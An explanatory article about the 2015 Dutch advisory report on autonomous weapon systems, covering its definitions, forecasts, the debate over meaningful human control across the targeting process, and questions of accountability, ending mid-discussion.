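# The 2015 Dutch advisory report "Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control"

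## Why the Dutch government asked for advice, and who gave it

*Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015) is an advisory report to the Dutch government about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) wrote it with the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), a panel of lawyers. They said armed forces may use such weapons if humans keep meaningful control over the whole process of deciding on an attack. They thought existing law was adequate and a moratorium was neither advisable nor feasible.

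The AIV advises government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development cooperation, and works through standing committees. The CAVV, a permanent committee of independent experts in international law appointed by Royal Decree, has a narrower task. It answers general questions about what the law requires and does not investigate facts. The two had already written a joint report on cyber warfare in 2011. Neither makes policy, and the government sometimes disagrees with their advice, but Dutch law gives the foreign minister three months from receiving a CAVV report to tell parliament publicly what the government thinks of it.

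### A dispute that began in 2013

The debate was mostly about possible future weapons, but the Dutch armed forces already owned some that could run largely by themselves. These included the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that defends navy ships against incoming missiles at close range, and the Patriot, a ground-based missile system for air defence. Operators decide how automatically each system runs, and they automate more as the threat grows and the time to react shrinks.

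In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics", which he presented to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May. Heyns believed that weapons which choose and attack their own targets violate human dignity, and in the report he urged states to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using them until an international framework was in place. Also in April 2013, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and several other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to PAX (2015), the coalition wants a ban on weapons that, once active, select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention.

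Van Ojik of the green party GroenLinks raised the subject of "killer robots" in the Dutch parliament in November 2013, during the defence budget debate. The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, replied on 26 November in a letter to parliament, the Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2013). She wrote that the armed forces were not working on these weapons and had no plans to, and that existing law applied in full to such weapons. Regulating their development would be hard, she added, because the line between military and civilian robotics is often unclear. She welcomed Heyns's recommendation that states review new weapons strictly. The letter took no position on the moratorium, although that was the reason for writing it.

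A week later the lower house voted down a motion by Van Ojik on autonomous robot weapons. Six parties, all in opposition, supported it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming aangehouden motie begroting Defensie* (2013). The argument resumed on 23 April 2014 in a committee debate on armed drones, which the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2014) records word for word. Van Ojik argued that nobody can hold an autonomous drone accountable for what it has done. Vuijk, of the governing liberal party VVD, answered that somebody had programmed the machine, switched it on and given it its orders, a position close to the one the two advisory bodies later took.

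### The law on which the government relied

"Existing law" meant mainly international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules.

Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may aim only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take part in the fighting. Someone who fires a gun into the air at a wedding is still protected, although a sensor may pick up much the same thing as it would from a civilian who is fighting.

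*Proportionality* limits attacks even on lawful targets. An attack is illegal if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Levelling an apartment block full of people to kill one sniper would ordinarily be illegal. The test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in good faith from the information available at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Counting casualties is not enough either, because the commander also has to judge what the military gain is worth.

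*Precaution* is a continuing duty to spare civilians while planning and carrying out an attack. Attackers must verify the target, choose the weapon and timing carefully, warn civilians when possible, and call off the attack if circumstances change. For example, a commander who can destroy a bridge at night, when it is empty, should not do it at rush hour.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law permits it. (A British NGO active in this debate is also called Article 36.) A bullet that explodes on contact with the human body would fail this review because it causes unnecessary suffering. The Netherlands set up a committee for these reviews in 1978 and re-established it in 2007. The committee advises the Minister of Defence, and its members come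 from the ministry and the armed forces. The reviewers therefore belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, though they may consult outsiders, including NGOs.

States that want to restrict a whole class of weapons can negotiate under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention contains mostly general provisions, and the restrictions are in five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. In 1996, for example, the parties could agree only on tighter restrictions on landmines, so the states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated a separate treaty the next year.

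Experts met informally under the CCW in May 2014 and April 2015 to discuss autonomous weapons. They did not agree even on what an autonomous weapon is.

### The request of 7 April 2015

The foreign minister, Bert Koenders, and Hennis-Plasschaert sent the Dutch government's request, *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen* (2015), to the chairs of the two bodies in the month of the second CCW meeting. They repeated the position of November 2013 and warned that, although fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, it was no longer far-fetched to think that somebody would develop them in the longer term.

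What had changed since 2013 was the diplomacy. At the first CCW meeting, the ministers wrote, a consensus had seemed to form around a new idea, meaningful human control, as a way to tell whether an autonomous weapon meets ethical norms. Opinions about its content still differed widely. The experts at that meeting had also discussed whether a weapon that fails an ethical test thereby breaks the law. The ministers put five questions to the two bodies:

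1. What part can autonomous weapons, or autonomous functions within weapons, play in military operations now and in the future?
2. Will these weapons change the way people answer for the use of force, given the ethical issues involved? Can meaningful human control help here, or some other concept?
3. The CAVV had advised in 2013 that the same law governs every weapon, however autonomous, and that this law was adequate for armed drones. Does the debate on autonomous weapons give reason to add to that advice or change it?
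4. What do the two bodies think of Heyns's call for a moratorium on the development of fully autonomous weapons?
5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

To answer question 3, the CAVV had to review its own opinion. The government also had a stake in the answer. In *Kabinetsreactie op advies nr. 23*, Timmermans and Hennis-Plasschaert (2013) had praised the drone advice as thorough, and the cabinet had endorsed its main conclusion. Both the CAVV and the government had therefore already taken a position, though that doesn't make the eventual answer wrong.

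In questions 2 and 3, the Dutch letter has "fully" in brackets before "autonomous", so it is unclear whether the ministers meant existing weapons or weapons that might one day escape human direction altogether. The advisers had to separate the two before they could answer the questions.

The ministers' request is imprecise in a second way, which the English translation obscures. Question 2 refers to "meaningful human control" in English, but the Dutch original has *betekenisvolle menselijke interventie* (meaningful human intervention), the phrase the ministers used throughout. Intervention suggests that a person can still halt or redirect the weapon once it is under way. Control can be broader, because a commander who chooses the weapon, the type of target, the area and the duration has some control over the result even if nobody can call the weapon back. A strict test of intervention would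 therefore exclude weapons that a test of control would allow, and the report's main finding depends on the broader reading.

The ministers were probably just describing the concept that diplomats in Geneva called "meaningful human control" in English, which had no settled Dutch translation. PAX used *interventie* when setting out the campaign's demand, and Vuijk and Van Ojik both used it in 2014, from opposite sides. *Controle* is also ambiguous in Dutch, where it can mean checking as well as command. In the Dutch text of the request letter, for example, the Goalkeeper and Patriot are *onder controle* of their operators, while in the English version the operators continuously monitor them.

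The Dutch edition of the Advisory Council on International Affairs' report, *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), keeps the word *interventie* when it quotes question 2, but uses *controle* in its title and in the chapter on the concept. That chapter defines *controle* without mentioning the change. Probably nobody intended to change the meaning, but a Dutch reader who took the ministers' question literally got an answer to a slightly different question.

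### The joint committee

The AIV and the CAVV formed a joint committee of eight, four from each body. Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant-general, chaired it. He, Isabelle Duyvesteyn and Bibi van Ginkel came from the AIV's peace and security committee, and Mirjam van Reisen came from its committee on development cooperation. The CAVV sent the international lawyers Terry Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner. Cees Homan, a retired major general of marines, served as corresponding adviser. Five civil servants acted as liaison officers, three from Foreign Affairs and two from Defence, the ministries that had asked for the advice.

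This was a committee of lawyers and security specialists, and it went outside for much of its technical and ethical expertise. The Advisory Council on International Affairs lists four experts whom the committee consulted:

- Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology
- L.J.H.M. Kester, a senior scientist working on sensor systems at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research
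- M.M. Louwerse, professor of cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence at Tilburg University
- Miriam Struyk, who ran the security and disarmament programme at PAX

Two doctoral students, Merel Ekelhof and D.R. Saxon, attended the meetings as observers and shared their knowledge. Struyk and Ekelhof (2013) had argued that many of the supposed advantages of autonomous weapons were doubtful or barely attainable, and that the advantages in no way outweighed the drawbacks. Struyk, as a consulted expert, and Ekelhof, as an observer, could inform the discussion, but neither had a vote on the text.

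The debate continued while the committee prepared its advice. On 11 May, Koenders (2015) passed the request to parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*. The minister also had to promise a response to a new report by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic on the lack of accountability for "killer robots", which question 2 also covered. On 28 July, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs called in an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control.

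Because the technology and the diplomacy were both changing, the committee chose to focus on the next ten years and consider the more distant future only briefly. Several of the report's most confident statements, such as the one that humans will remain responsible for judging distinction, proportionality and precaution, are therefore qualified with "for at least the next 10 years". This focus let the committee avoid much speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. It also meant that the committee's firmest advice extended only to October 2025, while the campaigners' objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had no time limit.

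The ministers had asked for the report in time for the parliamentary budget debate that autumn. The AIV adopted it on 2 October 2015 and the CAVV on 12 October, and parliament received it with the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' letter of 30 October, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2015). The cabinet responded with the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2016), dated 4 March 2016. This was more than a month past the legal deadline, even counting from the day the report went to parliament.

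## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what the report forecast

The ministers had written that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Whether they were right depended on the definition, and the experts in Geneva had not agreed on one. The committee wrote its own in the report's first chapter, and several of its forecasts depend on that definition.

### From critical functions to a definition

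Few people object to weapons performing tasks such as navigating or landing without human help. The committee followed the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in focusing on two *critical functions*, selecting a target and attacking it. A drone that refuels itself in mid-air is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a pilot carries out every attack.

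Specialists call the process of deciding on a target the *loop*, and they sort weapons by the human's place in it. The committee took its three categories from a 2015 working paper by the American analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person chooses the target and the weapon does the rest. Examples are the latest Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators can redirect in flight, and fire-and-forget missiles, which they cannot.
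- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon chooses its own targets, always of a type that people know in advance, while an operator watches and can step in. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot work this way.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon also chooses its own targets, but nobody can halt an attack after activation. The main example is the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that searches a set area for a set time and attacks enemy radars that fit its criteria. The people who launch it know what kind of target it will attack, but not which one.

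The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV adopted a definition that covers only weapons with the human out of the loop. Such a weapon "selects and engages targets" without human intervention, which excludes the Tomahawk and the fire-and-forget missile because a person has already chosen their targets. The targets must match "certain predefined criteria", so people decide beforehand what kind of thing the weapon may attack. The weapon acts only after "a human decision to deploy" it, and whoever deploys it understands that no human can stop an attack once it has begun. This last condition excludes the Goalkeeper and the Patriot.

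The English edition defines an autonomous weapon twice, in slightly different words. In chapter I the weapon "engages" targets that match "criteria", and in chapter VII it "attacks" targets that match "characteristics". The difference is probably due to loose translation, and it does not affect the argument.

The committee distinguished the narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and engages a particular target, from the wider loop, which is the whole targeting process from setting the objective to assessing the result. An autonomous weapon leaves humans out of the narrow loop only. The committee reserved the term *fully autonomous weapon* for one that would leave humans out of both loops and would itself choose the military objective and the time and place of the attack.

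The committee described the fully autonomous weapon in several ways that do not quite match. In one passage, it runs the entire targeting process. In another, it adapts to its surroundings and attacks targets that nobody programmed or anticipated. A weapon that a commander sends out, but that has learned for itself what to attack, fits the second description but not the first. It isn't clearly an ordinary autonomous weapon either, because nobody wrote down its targeting criteria. Machine learning is more likely to produce this kind of weapon than one that plans its own campaigns.

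### Hard cases

The clause about stopping an attack produces odd results. If an engineer added a radio link to the Harpy so that operators could call it off, it would no longer be an autonomous weapon under the definition, even though it would still search for, choose and attack targets exactly as before.

The link matters less when operators are too slow to use it, which the committee conceded can happen. The people supervising a Goalkeeper or a Patriot may not have time to prevent a wrong engagement, and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards. That is still useful for a gun that fires repeatedly, because it prevents a second mistake, but much less useful for a weapon that makes a single attack.

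Jamming makes it harder to say which weapons are autonomous. The definition refers to what people understand when they deploy the weapon, so the same equipment arguably counts as autonomous if the commander expects the enemy to cut the radio link, but not if the commander expects the link to hold. Read literally, the definition might even cover a landmine, since humans lay it, it goes off under anything heavy enough, and nobody can call it back.

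The committee also wrote in chapter VII that a workable definition must clearly separate existing weapons with autonomous functions from the autonomous weapons of the future. Its own definition does not do this, because it counts the Harpy, which already existed, as an autonomous weapon.

For people who build and use weapons, though, the definition has real advantages. An engineer can specify and test predefined criteria, which is more than one can say for a phrase like "thinks for itself". The human decision to deploy ties the weapon to the way armed forces actually plan attacks, and directs attention to the moment when a commander can still refuse. The committee insisted that such a weapon makes no decisions at all and merely follows human rules when its sensors pick up certain signals. (A few lines earlier, it had written that the weapon "decides" which target to attack.)

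### Whose definition?

In a footnote, the committee wrote that its definition reflects those of Human Rights Watch, the ICRC, Christof Heyns and the US Department of Defense, among others. The US definition, however, includes the first part of the Dutch one but not the last. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the 2012 US directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator".

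The difference is substantive. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive included a class of "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which forces could use to defend manned bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. The Goalkeeper does roughly this job. The 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes systems whose operators can override them.

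The footnote is fairer to Human Rights Watch. PAX (2015), citing a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, described the usual definition as covering only weapons with the human out of the loop. The ICRC's position lies somewhere in between. It shared the committee's focus on critical functions, but in April 2015 it asked states to consider autonomy in those functions generally, and the Goalkeeper has considerable autonomy in them.

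In 2021 the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV updated their advice at the government's request. They said they were keeping the 2015 definition but dropping the loop terms, which had not helped the international talks. They replaced those terms with a five-level scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey devised and the scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed further. At the lowest level, a human chooses the targets and starts any attack. At the highest, the weapon does both without further human involvement, following goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission. The two bodies called weapons at this level fully autonomous and considered them incompatible with international humanitarian law.

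The two bodies listed the Harpy as semi-autonomous, using a category from the French defence ministry's ethics committee for weapons that cannot change their own programmed criteria. But the Harpy seems to belong at the highest level, and it is still autonomous under the 2015 definition, which they said they had kept. The table applies the definitions to three weapons.

| Weapon | 2015 report | US directive | 2021 update |
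|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Not autonomous | Autonomous, with supervision | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Listed as semi-autonomous, but fits the level for fully autonomous weapons |
| A weapon that sets its own military objectives | Fully autonomous | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |

The confusion extended beyond the Netherlands. In 2026, while another update of the American directive was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that "autonomous weapons" still had "no settled meaning".

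In a part of its response headed "the loop as loophole", PAX objected that the committee had relied on its choice of terms instead of an argument. PAX argued that stretching the loop to cover the whole targeting process allowed the committee to find human control over any weapon that somebody had decided to launch. Under that definition, the only weapon without human control would be one that might never exist and that no state would want. PAX wrote that this leaves readers feeling that the committee has defined the problem away.

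This criticism has some merit. PAX looked for human control in the narrow loop, so the weapons it called "fully autonomous", which the campaign wanted to ban, are close to those the committee called merely autonomous. A reader who knew the campaign's vocabulary could easily take the committee's reassurance about fully autonomous weapons to cover those weapons too. But the committee openly called the Harpy autonomous, described how it works and asked when its use would be legal. PAX really objects to the committee's answer that control in the wider loop can be enough.

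### What the committee expected by 2025

The committee expected weapons to stay under meaningful human control, and humans to make the legal judgments about attacks, until at least October 2025. It expected swarms of small machines to enter service in the same period. Its forecast about fully autonomous weapons covered "the next few decades". It also expected autonomous weapons to play a limited part on the battlefield, but gave no single end date for this forecast.

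The committee's most specific forecast was about swarms. It reasoned that many small, cheap machines, each following simple rules, could together overwhelm defences that would stop any one of them. This forecast came true years before the forecast period ended. According to the 2021 update, Israel became the first country to operate swarms of AI-controlled military drones, during that year's fighting in Gaza.

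The committee had several reasons for expecting a limited battlefield role:

- In many modern wars, fighters hide among civilians and there is no clear front line, so a weapon that matches targets to preset criteria has few places where it can safely operate.
- Such weapons are little use for winning over a local population.
- New technology usually joins older forces without replacing them, as air forces had joined armies.

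Existing weapons, which mostly defended ships and bases or attacked specific types of equipment, therefore seemed a good guide to the next ten years.

Autonomous weapons have not replaced soldiers, so the core of this forecast held, but its assumption about the kind of war held up less well. In 2020 Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh with regular forces, including air defences that a machine can recognise far more easily than it can recognise a guerrilla. Azerbaijan's arsenal included the Harpy and other munitions that find and attack targets by themselves, and according to the update, its Turkish drones gave it a decisive advantage. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a long war between large armies, in which both sides have used drones in great numbers. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons, so these wars do not refute the forecast,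 but they do show that the committee generalised too much from one type of conflict.

The committee's caution looks more justified on land. The Uran-9, a remotely controlled Russian tank with some autonomous functions, performed poorly in Syria when it moved far from its operators and into difficult terrain. The 2021 update ranked land as the hardest environment for intelligent machines, because conditions there can vary so much, and air as one of the easier ones.

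Whether weapons stayed under meaningful human control until 2025 depends almost entirely on what counts as control. The committee counted the decision to launch as control, so a Harpy is under control if the commander knows enough about the weapon, the likely targets and the area. PAX wanted human control over selecting and attacking targets. By that standard, the forecast was already wrong when the committee made it, because the Harpy was operational. The update's authors judged that many new weapons were under "a form of" human control, but they included the Harpy among those weapons.

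Even on the committee's own terms, the forecast is hard to confirm for every army, because outsiders seldom learn what a commander knew before a launch. It is harder still to confirm for armed groups. Islamic State was attacking with drones by 2017, and according to the update, such groups pay little attention to the laws of war. The United States, the leading military power, did not require a human in the narrow loop, although officials often cited such a requirement. Michael Horowitz, the analyst whose categories the committee had borrowed, pointed this out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

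### Legal judgments and the committee's view of AI

The forecast that humans would make the legal judgments was partly a prediction that weapons would not be able to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution by themselves, at least in most situations. It also included a rule that the people who deploy a weapon must make sure its use is legal, however capable the weapon becomes.

The committee's prediction about machines was not entirely consistent with the rest of its report. It described the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can recognise when an intruder raises his arms in surrender, but wrote in the next chapter that no weapon in the foreseeable future would be able to tell a fighting soldier from one who has surrendered. The two statements are compatible only if the second is about battlefields in general. The sentry gun guards a zone closed to civilians and looks for one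 conventional gesture, which wounded soldiers in a crowded street may not make.

The committee based this prediction on its view of artificial intelligence, which it divided into limited systems (such as spam filters and the chess computer Deep Blue), general AI at the human level, and superintelligence. It wrote that computers could process data quickly but were poor at grasping concepts and context, and much worse than humans at interpreting sounds and images. General AI would require far more computing power and a better understanding of the human brain. Estimates of how long this would take varied, but averaged several decades.

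The estimate of "several decades" now looks much too long, and this part of the report has aged worst. The 2021 update already listed image recognition among AI's greatest successes, along with simulation, logistics and decision support. But it also found that weapons learned only to a limited degree, and that poor robustness and high energy use often kept AI out of operations. Since then, general-purpose models have learned to interpret images and speech and to reason about context in ordinary language, mostly through training on enormous amounts of data and without any breakthrough in understanding the brain.

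The prediction about legal judgments still seems to have held for its ten years, although one of the main reasons for it has weakened a good deal. The self-guided weapons in the 2021 update search for targets that match their programming, but they do not weigh the value of destroying a bridge against the lives of the people on it. A general-purpose model could produce a plausible paragraph on that question, but a commander would also need to know that its answers were reliable in combat, when sensors fail and the enemy uses deception.

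AI's success in supporting decisions raises a different problem. The committee worried mostly about machines in the narrow loop and relied on humans in the wider one. It mentioned that computers might one day take over part of command and control, but treated this as a distant possibility. Software that proposes targets or plans enters the wider loop much sooner, without any weapon becoming fully autonomous.

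### Fully autonomous weapons and "years, not decades"

The committee thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully autonomous weapons within the next few decades. Doing so would require great advances in AI, and the committee did not see why a state would want such a weapon. Its doubt is reasonable for a weapon that sets its own objectives, because armed forces want speed and protection from jamming, and a weapon can have both while people still choose the objective.

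Only eleven years have passed, so it's too early to call this forecast right. The technical half of the argument is also much weaker than it was in 2015, so the forecast now depends more on what states want. The committee also saw that a state might lose control without wanting to, as systems became more complex or began to change their own rules, and for that reason it recommended that governments watch the technology closely.

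AI researchers had sounded far more alarmed that summer, writing in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". The institute at one point counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. PAX found it strange that the committee had set aside the judgment of so many experts.

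However, both forecasts could be right, because the signatories were forecasting a different weapon. They meant weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet "certain pre-defined criteria". The committee would class that as an autonomous weapon, not a fully autonomous one. The signatories also wrote that deployment would be feasible "practically if not legally", while the committee's doubts about attacks on people were mainly about whether a machine could obey the law.

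The signatories' forecasts have held up well for the weapons they had in mind. Munitions that choose their own targets were used in a war within about five years, although the update describes attacks on defence installations, not a hunt for individuals. The signatories also expected such weapons to become cheap and spread to terrorists. By 2021 Turkey was exporting low-cost armed drones to several countries, and the update described armed groups as a growing threat because they could develop advanced weapons of their own. The committee had written very little about these groups, as PAX complained at the time.

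PAX argued more broadly that ten years was too short a horizon for a technology with such large and uncertain risks, and that the committee might misjudge even that period. It also thought that waiting five years to review the advice was too passive. The committee's ten-year forecast was more accurate than PAX feared. But when the AIV and the CAVV returned to the subject in 2021, they called developments since 2015 alarming and the subject "very urgent", much closer to the tone PAX had wanted from the start.

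## Meaningful human control over the whole targeting process

In chapter IV of their report, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV explained why, and under what conditions, they thought launching a weapon like the Harpy could count as controlling it.

### Three components and a button

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had proposed three components of meaningful human control. The committee adopted them with small changes in wording:

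- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Engineers design the weapon and test it in realistic conditions, and armed forces train their people properly, so that they use it judiciously.

A commander does not have to know everything or even see the target. Fighter pilots often fire at aircraft that appear only on their instruments, and the committee accepted this as an informed decision. It expected more knowledge from someone who deploys an autonomous weapon, because that person cannot correct a mistake later. The committee borrowed an example from the NGO Article 36, in which a weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape attacks a school bus. The commander therefore has to know how the weapon recognises a target and what else in the area might look like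 one.

The committee gives the example of an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, without any other information. This operator is in the narrow loop and approves every attack, but does not have meaningful control. A commander who launches a Harpy after studying the area has more influence on the result. It is therefore not enough to ask whether a human approves each attack.

Horowitz and Scharre derived the components partly from how armed forces use weapons today, and they insisted that any usable concept must take account of that practice. A weapon already in service will rarely fail a test built this way. The two analysts were also more tentative than the committee, which made meaningful human control a condition for every deployment. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, said in a statement that it was not judging whether the concept was useful or necessary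 (CNAS, 2015).

The ministers had asked whether other concepts might help, and the committee considered *judgment* and *predictability*. It found *judgment* too narrow because control always includes judgment, but people can judge without controlling anything. It also found *predictability* too narrow, although a commander needs a predictable weapon and predictable surroundings to foresee roughly what will happen. The committee noted that international opinion seemed to be converging on meaningful human control.

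These reasons are rather weak. When nobody can recall a weapon, the commander's control consists almost entirely of judging beforehand and relying on the weapon to behave predictably. "Judgment" might therefore have been a more accurate word than "control", though a less reassuring one. The committee itself wrote that the commander judges whether "to relinquish further direct control" over selecting and attacking targets.

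### Control over what?

Article 36, the NGO that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, wanted humans to control each individual attack. Its paper *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* argued that the principles of humanity require people to reason morally about individual attacks, and that a new treaty should state this. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts that favours a ban, went further and wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" at the time of an attack, and a way to abort the attack quickly.

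The committee replied to ICRAC that people have fought without a live view of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons let people redirect or abort an attack in flight. It chose to assess control over the wider loop because the human intention to use lethal force is so important there.

The comparison with the catapult is only partly convincing. A catapult's stone lands within seconds, roughly where somebody aimed it, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack much later, and no human has picked its target.

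### One anti-radar weapon in six phases

NATO's targeting process has six phases, and the table follows an anti-radar weapon like the Harpy through them. The phases and legal questions come from the report, but the mission, people and all numbers are invented.

| Phase | Who decides what (invented) | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | The government and the commander decide to open a stretch of coast to transport aircraft, and set the rules of engagement. | Do the objectives fit the mandate and the law? |
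| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Intelligence staff list one model of mobile air-defence radar as a target. They put the local hospital on the no-strike list. | Distinction |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners compare an air strike with the anti-radar weapon and recommend the weapon, which puts no pilot at risk. | Distinction and precaution |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander reads the estimate of civilian harm and assigns the weapon. | Proportionality and precaution |
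| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Planners limit the weapon to that radar model, an area of 10 by 10 kilometres and 40 minutes. The commander approves the launch and an operator activates the weapon. | Proportionality and precaution |
| 6. Assessment | Staff establish what the weapon hit, whom it harmed and what to change next time. | Did the attack comply with all the rules? |

The weapon does its own selecting and attacking at the end of phase 5. Everything else in the table is a human decision, which is why the committee thought the narrow loop gave a misleading picture. (Its own table came with a warning that real targeting is less tidy and often returns to earlier steps.)

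The three limits largely determine how much control the commander has. The committee accepted the argument of the NGO Article 36 that control weakens as a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses broader target criteria or searches among more things that might match them. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposed a similar test based on time, geography and discernment.

Suppose the hospital is just inside the area, but staff have never seen a radar within three kilometres of it. Fifteen minutes after the launch, a radar crew drives from the hills, parks next to the hospital and switches on the radar. The radar is still a military target and its signal still matches, so the weapon attacks. The no-strike list does not prevent the attack, because the weapon recognises radars and not hospitals. The estimate of civilian harm was based on a radar in the hills.

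If the likely harm to the hospital is now excessive, the rule of precaution requires the attackers to call off the attack, which nobody can do with this weapon.

### The dispute in parliament

After the cabinet endorsed the advice, PAX supported its "loop as loophole" objection with cases similar to the hospital example in *Killer robots*, a policy brief of April 2016. An enemy tank might drive into a populated area after the weapon is launched, fleeing civilians might come close to a target, or soldiers might surrender when nobody can stop the weapon any more. PAX also asked who would decide whether a weapon could search a street, a city or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and whether its target criteria could cover every man over 16.

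Several parties took up these objections that month. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) contains their questions and the ministers' written replies of 30 May. The Labour party PvdA, then in government, asked whether the wider loop made the definition too broad. GroenLinks wanted a human at least on the loop. The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether any control was still necessary after launch, and the liberal party D66 asked whether people should always be able to intervene.

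The ministers replied to D66 that their definition assumed nobody could intervene after launch. They told the SP that the critical phase, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets, may in principle run autonomously, provided there is enough human control before and after it and the use of the weapon is lawful. A commander who judges the weapon unsuitable because circumstances may change does not deploy it. For this reason, the ministers thought armed forces could lawfully use such weapons only in very few situations.

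This answers part of PAX's objection. If the commander knows that enemy crews tend to shelter beside hospitals, launching the weapon without accounting for that risk is wrong regardless of the outcome. The commander must either redraw the area to exclude the town or not launch the weapon.

But circumstances in war can always change, so the ministers' rule, read literally, would forbid almost every launch. They did not say how likely a change must be to rule one out. When the SP asked where the boundary lay, they answered that every situation is different and no exact boundary exists. If commanders may accept a small risk, some will eventually hit the hospital despite following the rule. D66 had also pointed out that commanders often work with incomplete or wrong intelligence, and the ministers did not address this.

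Control "after" the critical phase is also weaker than it sounds, because the patients are already dead by phase 6, when staff can learn from a mistake and investigators can find out who made it.

GroenLinks asked about weapons that attack several times. The ministers replied that humans must have meaningful control at every attack, which sounds close to what the NGO Article 36 wanted. They added that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from several attacks by several weapons. But several weapons normally need several launches, each with a fresh human decision, while a reusable autonomous weapon may need only one launch. The ministers did not explain how a commander who decides only on the first attack would control the later ones.

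The report called the ICRC's doubts understandable. The ICRC had found it unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control during the attack itself. By 2019 the ICRC had concluded that concepts such as control in the wider loop "do not adequately capture the requirement for human control" under humanitarian law.

Scholars disagree about the Dutch approach. The committee based its account of the six phases on a 2015 paper by Mark Roorda, who presented NATO's procedure as a way to ensure human control. Merel Ekelhof, the doctoral student who had observed the committee's meetings, later studied human control through the practice of military targeting. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite both of them alongside the report in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, published with ICRAC, but call the Dutch approach "overly permissive".

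They mainly argue that the approach suits *deliberate* targeting, in which planners already know that a target exists and roughly where it is. It hardly covers *dynamic* targeting, in which a weapon looks for targets of opportunity. The difference matters most for weapons that circle for a long time near civilians, because the state still has a duty to protect those civilians but has given up its means of doing so.

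Amoroso and Tamburrini also think that demanding the same control over every weapon, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles, would be too strict. By default they want a human to choose each target, with internationally agreed exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Under the default rule, an operator would have seen the radar's new position and could have spared the hospital. But the rule requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and the ability to work without one is among the main military attractions of these weapons.

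Their proposal fits the hospital case better than the committee's does. The wider loop gives people real control over a short search of an empty stretch of sea, where little can change between the launch and the attack, but less control over a town, where the commander's information quickly becomes outdated.

### Who is responsible for a violation?

The ministers' second question was about accountability. The committee's answer has four steps:

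1. For at least the next ten years, a human will decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon.
2. That human may deploy it only with sufficient certainty that the attack will respect distinction, proportionality and precaution.
3. Deploying it without that certainty is unlawful, so the violation lies in a human act.
4. Responsibility therefore shifts to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it. It does not disappear.

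The argument is sound but incomplete, because an unlawful act is not always a crime. Criminal courts also look at what the accused knew and intended, so the committee considered three situations.

In the simplest case, a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, and the weapon's programming may help prove intent.

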